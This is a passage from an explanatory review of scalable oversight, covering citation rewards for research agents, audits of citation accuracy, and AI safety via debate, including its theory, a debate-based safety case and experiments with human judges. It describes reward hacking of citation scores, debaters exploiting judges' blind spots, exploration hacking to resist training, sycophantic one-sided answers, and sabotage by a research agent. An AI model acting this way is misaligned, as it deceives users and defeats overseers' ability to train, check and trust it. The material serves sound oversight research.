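The reward for the whole report also depends on whether the citations point to passages that the model really retrieved:

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of cited sources that exist

Suppose a model makes three claims to the borrower. "You may repay at any time" cites clause 4 and scores 1. "Repaying early costs nothing" also cites clause 4, but a lenient judge calls it partly supported, so it scores 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. "You will save $600 in interest" needs a citation but has none, so it scores 0. The three scores average 0.56 and the only cited source exists, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 = 0.73.

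The model can raise this score to 1 by finding and citing the fee in clause 9, citing the payment schedule for the interest, and working out the loss. It can also get 1 by deleting the second and third claims. The answer is then only "You may repay at any time", with a perfect citation, and the borrower doesn't learn about the fee. The formula also gives 0.4 to a report whose sources all exist but support none of its claims.

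The rubrics are meant to catch omissions like this. If the model that wrote them had found clause 9, it would probably have included a criterion that the answer mention the fee, and the short answer would have lost marks. Rubrics can also discourage cheating on the citation reward. Shao and colleagues describe a model that copies retrieved text word for word to make its citations look precise, and a new negative criterion can penalise this. Quote-Tuning rewards the same kind of copying, which can be good or bad depending on what the reader needs.

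On 100 questions about scientific literature, DR Tulu's citation precision, roughly the share of citations that back their claims, rose from 65.3% after supervised fine-tuning to 90.5% after reinforcement learning. Its citation recall, roughly the share of claims with the backing they need, rose from 51.6% to 71.6%. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 77.4% for precision and 43.1% for recall. A Google model judged this test and an OpenAI model judged the training, so the gains did not come only from fitting DR Tulu to one judge, though the two judges may share some errors.

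It is much less clear how much of the gain came from the citation reward. Shao and colleagues switched it off after 650 training steps because it had stopped rising and was slowing training down. As a check, they continued training from that point for another 650 steps, both with and without it. The average score across four benchmarks was 60.6 with the citation reward and 61.2 without. On the science questions, where citation quality is part of the score, the reward made almost no difference.

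But both runs had already used the citation reward for 650 steps, so the comparison can't show whether the model needed it to learn good citation habits. Later in the main run, citation performance fell, and the researchers switched the reward back on for the last 650 steps. Perhaps a model learns the habit early, keeps it for a while and then slowly loses it without the reward. Testing that would take a run with no citation reward from the start, but Shao and colleagues, whose final run alone took 70 days, say it wasn't feasible to try every combination of rewards.

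Other developers use similar rewards. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) adapts DR Tulu's claim-by-claim scoring. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) compares the citations a model picks with a reference set, and gives a score of zero if the model has invented even one. DR Tulu's formula is far more lenient. One invented source among ten lowers the score by only 0.04 for being invented, plus whatever is lost on the claim it was cited for. Strictness makes sense for invented sources because software can detect them reliably, but it would be riskier for scoring whether a source supports a claim, because the judge's verdict is often uncertain.

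Judges also need the text of the cited source. Under one of the prompts that Shao and colleagues published for checking claims, a judge that has only a source's title should count the source as supporting the claim if the title suggests that the paper is likely to be relevant. This may be a sensible way to deal with missing text, but it means the judge checks the source's topic instead of whether it supports the claim. For example, a document called "Early repayment terms" would count as supporting a claim about those terms even if its text contradicted the claim.

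### Audits of systems in use

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine public search and research systems in August 2025, using 303 questions for each. Of these, 168 were debate questions, often worded to favour one side, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. Experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology supplied the rest.

The researchers split each answer into statements and downloaded the sources it listed. They then built two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The first grid recorded which sources each statement cited, and the second recorded which sources supported it, as judged by GPT-5. Citation accuracy is the share of citations in the first grid that are also marked as supporting in the second. A statement counts as unsupported if none of the listed sources supports it.

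| System | Accurate citations | Relevant statements without support | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 31.4% | 58.9% | 69.7% |

Even in the best system, about one citation in five didn't support the statement it was attached to. A long list of sources didn't guarantee quality either. YouChat listed an average of 57 sources per answer but didn't cite two-thirds of them in the text.

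Some of these figures look unreliable. Perplexity's reports had about 30 statements and six citations each. If 58% of the citations were accurate, a typical report had three or four accurate ones, yet hardly any of its relevant statements had support. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge had classed as irrelevant. The paper also gives two figures for the accuracy of Google's Gemini, 50.3% and 40.3%. When people repeated 100 of GPT-5's judgements of support, the correlation between their verdicts and GPT-5's was 0.62, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call moderate. The audit is good evidence that unsupported statements were common, but it is less reliable on how common they were in any one product.

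The last column measures how often answers were one-sided, meaning that they gave arguments for only one side of a debate question. Correct citations can't fix this, because a one-sided answer can cite every source accurately. When the researchers asked GPT-5 Deep Research for the case for and the case against on the same issue, it tended to take whichever side the question's wording favored. This is the clause 4 problem on a larger scale, combined with sycophancy, because the evidence the model leaves out depends on the user's wording.

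Other tests give quite different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on one benchmark of 100 research tasks ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another, which drew its tasks from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% on citation quality and 68% on factual accuracy. The tests differ in their questions, judges and definitions, so the difference between 94% and 65% is not evidence of a change over time. According to the same paper, benchmarks of this kind check the quality of reports and whether their claims are supported, but not whether the cited web addresses exist. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, for example, could not download about 15% of the sources and excluded them when calculating support.

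*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models on whether their links worked, whether the linked pages were on topic and whether the pages supported the claims. The third test was the hardest and separated the models most clearly. When the models searched more deeply, their scores on this test fell, which the paper attributes to information overload. Their scores on the other two tests stayed the same, so a developer who monitored only those would have missed the decline.

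These audits mostly check whether sources exist and support the claims. None of the measures described here shows whether a source shaped an answer.

### What readers do with citations

A citation can correct a reader's judgement only if the reader looks at it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran a randomised experiment with 303 people in March 2024. Each participant asked ten questions of their own choosing, read short answers from ChatGPT and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Some of those who saw citations were given random links taken from other people's questions.

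Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

Even the relevant citations had not shaped the answers (the fourth question in the table above). ChatGPT wrote its answer first, and the researchers then ran the text through Google and attached the top results. People still gave the model credit for the sources.

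Participants used the mouse to look at a citation in just under 10% of the answers that had any (193 of 1,976), and more than half of the participants never did so. They only had to hold the mouse over a citation to see its web address. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, but people who already had doubts were probably more likely to check, so this doesn't show that checking exposed bad answers.

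The participants received a flat two dollars for asking casual questions, and nothing depended on the answers. A borrower with $900 at stake might be more careful. GopherCite's raters rejected nearly all random sentences, which shows that they read the quotations, but reading them was their job, and the quotations were printed in front of them. Following a numbered link takes more effort than reading a printed sentence, so the results for links may understate how carefully people would check quotations.

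Ding and colleagues measured trust rather than accuracy, since people asked whatever they liked and there was no list of right answers to score the responses against. Higher trust is good only if the answers are trustworthy. The experiment by Wen and colleagues, which did record accuracy, gives some reason for caution, because even people who had the whole passage were misled by evidence picked from it.

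To find out whether citations improve judgement, researchers would need to show people a mixture of right and wrong answers, with and without quotations, and count how often they misjudge the answers. Some of the wrong answers should include quotations that are exact and relevant but misleading, like the one from clause 4. If people accept those answers more often than wrong answers with no quotation, then training on their ratings would teach a model to look for misleading quotations.

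## Setting up a debate and what theory says it can achieve

The answer that quoted clause 4 could mislead the borrower because nobody had a reason to bring up clause 9. Debate gives a second model a reason to do so. How much debate can achieve depends on its rules, what the debaters can compute, and the judge.

### The rules

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models, usually called Alice and Bob, argue over one question:

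1. Both see the question and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which of them said the most useful true things.
4. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so they can't profit by cooperating.

Training then makes each model more likely to argue in the ways that won. Alice and Bob can be copies of the same model, which keeps them evenly matched. A much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent can't refute. As in RLHF, a reward model can replace the human judge in most of the training debates. After training, the model can answer questions without holding a debate each time.

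Debaters, unlike lawyers, don't have to defend an assigned side, so if Alice gives the right answer, Bob can agree with it. In experiments, though, researchers often assign one debater a false answer to test whether a debater can win by lying.

Taking turns can favour whoever speaks first or last. The debaters could write each round's statements simultaneously, though models may find that game harder to learn. Another option is to hold two debates with the order swapped, but this doubles the judge's reading. Irving and colleagues found that order had a small effect in a test with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each image, and the debaters took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest debater won 87.4% of the games when it went first and 90.4% when it went second. With six random pixels and no debate, the judge recognised only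 59.4% of the digits.

The test also showed the value of making debaters commit to an answer at the start. Those two win rates average 88.9%, but the average fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a false digit and won if the judge made any mistake.

A debate follows a single line of argument. In an example from the 2018 paper, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice says that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They never discuss the beaches or the weather. If both debaters are good, each has picked its strongest point, so the line they follow is evidence about the ones they left out. For the same reason, refuting one of an opponent's points is enough to win, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for leaving points unanswered. A human judge may find this unnatural and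 still believe a liar's most moving point after the opponent has refuted a different one.

Lies may be harder to defend than to refute, because a liar must keep adding claims to protect the first one, and each new claim is another chance to get caught. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls this the central assumption of debate. It raises the questions of whether the assumption holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are more persuasive than they are.

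### A dispute over 1,024 payments

Suppose a company made 1,024 payments that add up to $500,000, and Alice claims the total is $500,300. The judge has time to look at only one payment.

The judge asks Alice for the totals of payments 1 to 512 and 513 to 1,024. Her two figures have to add up to $500,300, so at least one of them must be false. She says $240,300 and $260,000. Bob, who has added up the payments, says the first figure is wrong. Alice now has to split that figure between payments 1 to 256 and 257 to 512, and Bob again points to the false half. Each round halves the number of payments in dispute, from 1,024 at the start to one after ten rounds. Alice is left claiming that payment 417 was $650. The judge opens the record, sees $350 and declares Bob the winner.

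Alice could have spread the extra $300 over many payments, but that would have given Bob more false figures to challenge. If her total had been right, she could have given a true figure at every split, and the record of the last payment would have matched her figure whichever halves Bob chose. The judge makes ten small additions and opens one record, instead of making 1,023 additions. A million payments would take 20 rounds.

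The example is unusually favorable to debate because the judge can open a record that neither debater can forge, the total is exactly the sum of its parts, and Bob knows which half is false at each split. If he knew only that $500,300 was wrong, perhaps because the company's bank balance had fallen by exactly $500,000, he would have to guess at every split and would reach payment 417 about once in 1,024 debates.

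### The PSPACE result

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to work out what debate can achieve. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. Theorists use this as a rough definition of what is feasible. They model the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, H, that takes a question q and any statements about it and outputs yes or no.

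| What happens before the verdict | When the answer is yes | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | H(q) says yes | P |
| Alice makes a statement x | Some x makes H(q, x) say yes | NP |
| Alice states x, then Bob replies y | Some x makes H(q, x, y) say yes whatever y is | Σ₂P |
| They alternate, with more turns for longer questions | Alice has a winning move whatever Bob does at each turn | PSPACE |

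A sudoku shows the difference between P and NP. Filling in a very large grid may be too hard for the judge, but checking a completed one is easy. RLHF is similar, since raters reward answers they couldn't have written but can check.

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. There may be more possible games than anyone could examine, but someone who knows only the rules can watch two perfect players and see who wins. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which a perfectly played debate gives the right answer. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

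The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge follows a fixed procedure without mistakes, and that this procedure defines the right answer to the question. It doesn't show that training would produce perfect play. Irving and colleagues worried, for example, that two models might learn to be honest and get out of practice at exposing lies, after which lying would win debates again. They presented the result as an analogy that gives hope for debate between real models, not as a proof that it works.

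### Obfuscated arguments

In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in all the roles. The debaters argued about tricky physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics.

One problem was that dishonest debaters could stay vague and change what they meant when challenged. Barnes and Christiano's solution was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the later part of the argument. If the copy defines "force" differently from the opponent, the judge knows that the definition has changed. Cross-examination also extends what debate can do in theory. With it, perfect players can settle any problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems with exponentially long proofs, according to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025).

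Later in 2020, Barnes described another problem, obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could give an argument with so many steps that the honest debater couldn't find the mistake, even when sure the conclusion was wrong. Cross-examination didn't solve this, because the dishonest debater might not know where the mistake was either.

A version of the halving game shows how this happens. Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes that neither debater knows. She argues that it has no factors in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. A standard test quickly shows Bob that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them with an ordinary computer. So he can't tell which half of Alice's claim is false. He has to guess at every split, as he would if he knew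 only the bank balance, and he will almost certainly lose.

Here Bob could show the judge the test instead. In an argument about physics or business strategy, he may have no such shortcut and can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a liar can say the same about a long argument that is sound. Obfuscated arguments win if the judge ignores the complaint, but if the judge accepts it, debaters can reject any long argument, including the sound ones that debate was supposed to make checkable.

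The PSPACE theorem avoids the problem only because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, which would let Bob factor the number and point to the correct half each time.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded in *Scalable AI safety via doubly-efficient debate* (2023) by limiting the work that an honest debater has to do. The debate is "doubly" efficient because both the judge and the honest debater need only polynomial time. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one can do exponentially more computation.

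The basic procedure works for the payments example. Alice writes down the running total after every payment. Bob either accepts the list or names the first wrong line, and the judge checks only that line by adding its payment to the previous total. Bob only has to add up the 1,024 payments himself, because Alice has written out every step and he can check them in order.

Some steps may also be human judgements, and people don't always give the same answer. If 70% of people would call a contract clause unclear, a simulation of their judgement should output "unclear" 70% of the time. The 2018 protocol handled this randomness poorly, because Alice could choose an unlikely but possible outcome at each step and reach a conclusion that would almost never occur. In the 2023 version, she has to state the probability, and the debaters generate the random draw together so that neither controls it.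 If Bob disputes the 70%, the judge can test it by asking for the judgement many times.

The guarantee depends on two conditions. First, the final answer must not change much when those probabilities are slightly wrong. The second condition is more restrictive: there must be an argument of manageable length, with steps that people can check, which the honest debater can work through in full. A model might recognise a bad investment from thousands of earlier cases without being able to write out such an argument. In that case, the guarantee doesn't cover its answer, even if the answer is right.

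### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, deals more directly with obfuscated arguments and gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, divides her argument into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a claim on which she thinks his estimate is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge. Bob has to give estimates that Alice can't improve on, but he no longer has to find the mistake in her argument.

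Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each step a probability of 99.9%. If the steps were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the conclusion is doubtful by his estimates. To beat him, Alice would have to know which estimates were wrong. She doesn't, so she loses with an argument that would previously have won because nobody could find its flaw.

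An honest debater is guaranteed to be able to win with about as much computation as the opponent. Buhl and colleagues call the two debaters Alice and Bob, and Bob may need more computation than Alice, but only by a polynomial factor.

The main condition is stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. A sound argument with 1,000 steps can fail this test. If Bob gives every true step 99.9%, the conclusion again gets only 37%, and Alice can correct each estimate by only a tenth of a percentage point. An argument with several independent lines of support would do much better, because it survives a little doubt about any one of them. Buhl and colleagues note that the protocol gives no answer when an argument is unstable. This is safe, but the protocol won't be much use if most important questions lead to unstable arguments.

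They also point out that researchers haven't shown that polynomial-time algorithms can produce debaters good enough for the protocol, and that the protocol lacks cross-examination. Alice could therefore use a word in one sense in one claim and in another sense elsewhere, and the judge wouldn't notice because he sees only the last claim.

### How much the judge has to read

All of these protocols are meant to save the judge's time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how much time they could save. Their measure, Debate Query Complexity, is the smallest number of bits of the input and the debate that a judge must read to be sure of the right verdict. The debate itself can be any length.

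They break a computation down into logical steps called gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes out the result of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads which gate Bob has named, its two inputs and its output. Naming one of m gates takes about log₂(m) bits, so:

bits read ≤ log₂(m) + 3

Doubling the size of the computation adds only one bit to this limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same technique to show that reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length is enough to settle every problem in PSPACE. Debates with this little reading can settle only PSPACE problems, apart from a technical allowance for information prepared in advance.

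In the paper's example, checking an answer about a million bits of input takes about 20 queries. That is close to the minimum, since a judge must read at least log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, if every bit of the input could affect the answer. The upper limit depends on the size of the computation, and is 43 bits for one with a trillion gates. Letting the judge choose at random which bits to read lowers the minimum by at most about three bits.

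These figures don't convert into minutes of a person's time. Reading a zero or a one takes no expertise, whereas deciding whether a clause allows an exception may take a lawyer an hour. The proofs also go back to assuming debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never misreads anything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list limited debaters and judges that are language models among the problems still to solve. They also don't know whether debates between real models would need as few queries as the theory predicts. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) comes closer to measuring human effort by treating human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no, and looking for debates that consult it rarely.

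### Judges with shared blind spots

When the judge makes only one check, a mistake in that check decides the debate. Suppose the judge tends to misread a handwritten 3 as a 6, and payment 417 is a handwritten $350. Alice can confine her lie to that payment by claiming it was $650. Bob plays perfectly and leads the judge to the right record, but the judge reads $650 and declares Alice the winner.

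A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how safe the debate is. A judge who reads 95% of the 1,024 records correctly would misread about 51, and a liar needs to predict only one of those mistakes. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes how debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots, which makes debate vulnerable wherever the judge's errors are systematic. This is judge hacking, a form of reward hacking that exploits a judge's errors. People's errors do seem exploitable in this way. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetorical tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them.

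Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. A jury helps if its members tend to make different mistakes. But a majority does worse than a single juror on a point that most people get wrong, and a debater who can choose the point in dispute will look for a point like that.

Adding jurors also helps less when they make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests panels of language models as judges, gives a formula for how much an average of votes varies when errors are correlated. It implies that K jurors are worth this many independent ones:

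K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two jurors' errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With a correlation of 0.5, nine jurors are worth 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that figure above two. A company would therefore gain more from choosing jurors with different backgrounds than from hiring many similar ones, although some biases are common to nearly everyone.

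In his work on systematic error, Irving separates two ways debate can fail. In a full version of a debate, the debaters would follow every possible line of argument and people would judge the end of each. This would take far too long, so real debate is a shortcut meant to reach the same result. The shortcut might fail to match the full version, as happens with obfuscated arguments. But if people are biased, the full version may also give the wrong answer, and even a perfect shortcut would reproduce it. As an example of such bias, Irving gives research on AI safety, where people like to be optimistic about new methods.

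*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) argues that changing the rules may protect against some kinds of bias. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block claims that people are likely to get wrong. In the payments example, Bob could then object to handwritten records and ask for the bank's printed statement. This works only for biases that Bob can identify and has a reason to mention. For instance, if the judge is biased toward whoever speaks first, Bob won't mention it when he speaks first.

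### From a debate game to a safety case

Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, sketched the safety case a company would need to make before relying on a model trained by debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Much of the evidence their sketch calls for doesn't exist yet.

They imagine a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside an AI company. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, doing what would take people one or two weeks. It then sends out a report, and the company resets the datacentre. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as a report with faked results. They define honesty as giving correct answers, so an innocent mistake counts against the agent just as a lie does.

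| Claim | Support for it | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate almost as well as possible. | Further training brings little improvement, and a proof shows that strong debaters can exist with realistic computing power. | The agent may be holding back good arguments. |
| An agent that debates this well gives mostly correct answers. | The protocol matches the full version of the debate, and the full version is mostly right. | Arguments may be obfuscated or unstable, and judges may share a bias. |
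| The error rate stays low when the company uses the agent. | The company goes on debating the agent's actions and retraining it. | Retraining may come too late if a single error can do serious harm. |
| The errors that remain can't cause a disaster. | Sabotage takes many bad actions, and each reset interrupts any plan. | Sabotage may take fewer actions than expected, or copies of the agent may coordinate across resets. |

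A company would need all four claims. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a session, and sabotage would take at least 50 bad ones. With an error rate of 0.1%, the company should expect about 10 bad actions, too few for sabotage. If a shared bias among the judges hides errors and the true rate is 1%, it should expect about 100, which could be enough. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent would use every uncaught error in the most harmful way, because nobody can tell in advance which errors the judges will miss.

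The support for the first claim is especially weak. A model might resist being changed by training by avoiding certain strategies so that training never rewards them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, it might never use a particular counterargument, to keep people from learning about it, and its results would level off just as if it had learned all it could. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect this, such as continuing to train Bob against an unchanged Alice and seeing whether her score falls, but they say nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee against it. They also can't rule out that ordinary training will get stuck on a mediocre way of debating.

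For the second claim, they expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest things to secure. A company can check judges' decisions against known answers in mathematics, but the judges may do worse in fields where nobody can check the answers. As a safeguard, the sketch requires the finished report to pass several separate debates before the company uses it. Repeating the debate should catch random errors, but a bias common to all the debates could let a false report through every time.

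Experiments so far test only parts of this chain. For instance, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether debate helps a weaker judge recognise correct answers in fields where researchers can check them, but doesn't test the full safety case. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with the techniques of 2025. Even a completed version would cover only low-stakes uses, where a few mistakes can't do great harm.

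### Questions of value

The safety-case sketch leaves out questions that depend on value judgements, and the theorems do little to address them. Debate can divide the question of whether the borrower should lend to the brother into smaller ones, such as how often new cafés fail and how long it would take to replace the savings. Someone could look up or estimate those answers. But the debaters may eventually reach a question that the judge can't settle by checking a record, such as whether loyalty to a brother is worth a one-in-two chance of losing $5,000.

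In the theory, the judge's answer to that question is correct by definition. But two judges may answer differently, so Alice could win in front of one and lose in front of the other with the same arguments. A jury would settle the dispute, but it would replace the borrower's values with those of the majority. If the aim is an answer this borrower would endorse on reflection, the borrower is the obvious judge, but they cannot take part in thousands of training debates.

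Judging one part of a question may also not settle the whole question. Alice's total had to equal the sum of two halves, so a lie about the total always required a lie about one of them. There is no such rule for combining loyalty and financial security. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that focusing on one consideration works when the considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but might not work in general. A judge who sees only the last point in dispute may answer it sensibly without considering the loan as a whole, whereas endorsement on reflection requires weighing everything together.

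Irving and colleagues also doubted whether argument would move people away from moral views that were wrong from the start. A debater who wants to win has no reason to challenge a prejudice that the judge will never give up, and may do better by appealing to it. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision, with plural and contested values separate from biased judgement. The two need different remedies. Better evidence or a more varied jury may correct a judge who misreads a payment, but if two well-informed people still disagree about what a brother is owed, someone has to decide whose answer the model should learn.

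## How well people judge debates

The theory of debate can assume a judge who never misreads a record, but a company has to use real people. Since 2022, several research groups have asked people to judge debates on questions with known answers and counted how often the judges chose the right side.

In the first experiments, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested debates on hard reading-comprehension questions, with one turn in one experiment and two in another. Neither format helped people answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes these as short debates without full access to the information. Short debates may end too soon. For example, in a debate about a loan contract with one turn each, one model can quote clause 4 and the other can quote the fee in clause 9, but the debate ends before the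 first can mention a waiver.

### Debates about a text the judge can't read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) reported the first clear success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters. Most people given 45 seconds with a story got its question wrong, while everyone given unlimited time got it right. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge could not. One debater argued for the right answer, and the other argued for the wrong answer that earlier readers had most often picked as the best decoy.

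A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge's screen highlighted genuine quotations in yellow, so debaters couldn't pass off an invented line as part of the story. But each debater chose where a quotation began and ended, and the judge couldn't read the sentence that came next. Together, the two debaters could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story per round.

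The judge gave a probability for each answer before the debate, updated it after every round, asked the debaters questions and decided when to stop. The judge's score was:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

This rule rewards judges for stating their real beliefs. A well-calibrated judge who is 80% sure can expect a score of −0.72 before the penalty, and one who is 90% sure can expect −0.47. The gain from moving from 80% to 90% therefore offsets the penalty for about five more rounds.

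Nineteen people took part, as both judges and debaters. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with long experience of Jewish legal argument.

For comparison, Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which one expert argues unopposed for an assigned answer. The assigned answer was wrong half the time. The consultant could write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge had the same amount to read per round.

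Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies and used 61% as much quoted text. In 46% of the judges' mistakes in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In a third of the mistakes in debates, the judge had stopped after one round or straight after switching sides, so nobody could respond to the judge's latest reasoning. In consultancies, 52% of mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

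Michael and colleagues concluded that more skilled experts should make debate work better and consultancy work worse. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, they found no difference between the two methods, which fits this conclusion but could have other causes. They added consultancy in June 2023, four months into the experiment, so the conditions weren't perfectly matched.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested the effect of skill with language models as debaters, again hiding the text from the judge. Making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate, and Carro and colleagues report that human judges benefited substantially. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes research from 2024 in which consultants argued without an opponent, and judges agreed more often with the stronger ones and became less accurate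 as a result.

### What hiding the text does to the results

Because the stories are fiction, judges can't know the answers beforehand. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge's first estimate was between 45% and 55%, so almost all the accuracy above 50% must have come from the debate. Hiding the text from judges also means that debaters know more than they do, as a future model might know more than the person supervising it.

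In these experiments, much of what the debaters do is show the judge passages the judge couldn't otherwise see. A borrower who can already read clause 9 but can't tell whether it applies needs a different kind of help. Everyone who read the stories without a time limit answered correctly, so the experiments don't suggest that people should judge a debate when they could read the document instead. Debate is meant for cases where nobody has the time to read the text or the training to follow the problem.

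The comparison with consultancy has its own limits. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy. But a consultant, unlike a chatbot, argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right only 50% of the time. A user who believed every answer from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time would do better than Michael and colleagues' judges did with debate.

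Michael and colleagues describe their version of consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the model is often trying to mislead. The ten-point gap is an estimate of how much an opponent helps in that situation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* instead uses a consultancy that doesn't force the model to argue for false answers.

### Contested claims about COVID-19

People supervising a chatbot often have an opinion before they read its answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 sceptics. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

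Each judge rated a claim true or false and gave a confidence rating, then spent three rounds with either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or a single GPT-4o consultant. The debaters and the consultant had relevant sources to cite, and the judge could ask questions. The judge then answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind, averaging about 11 minutes.

| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
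|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised mainstream judges' accuracy by 6.9 points, and consultancy lowered it by 7.5. The 15.2-point improvement in the paper's abstract is the gap between these judges' final scores under the two methods. Among sceptics the gap was 4.7 points. The main text gives this gap a p-value of 0.2, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five. A figure caption gives p < 0.01, but with about 220 sessions per group, 0.2 is far more plausible.

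The consultancy results show that advisers can be more persuasive when they are right and still spoil more answers than they correct. Consultants arguing for the right answer persuaded 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, while those arguing for the wrong answer persuaded 51% of the judges who had started out right. But more judges had started out right than wrong, so consultants who disagreed with the judge corrected about 62 answers and spoiled about 71.

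Debate helped mainly by preventing judges from switching to a wrong answer after starting with the right one. Mainstream judges made this switch in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Among judges who had been very sure of a wrong answer, consultancy corrected more (42%, compared with 33% for debate), though this difference could easily be due to chance.

Judges' confidence was also more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, which is better than judges did after consultancy.

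The judgements in the 896 sessions came from only 68 people, each of whom judged several claims.

### Unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues gave each participant a single session to avoid repeated judgements. After exclusions, they had 507 judgements from five experiments. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it funded exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable. The second seems more plausible to anyone who believes that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

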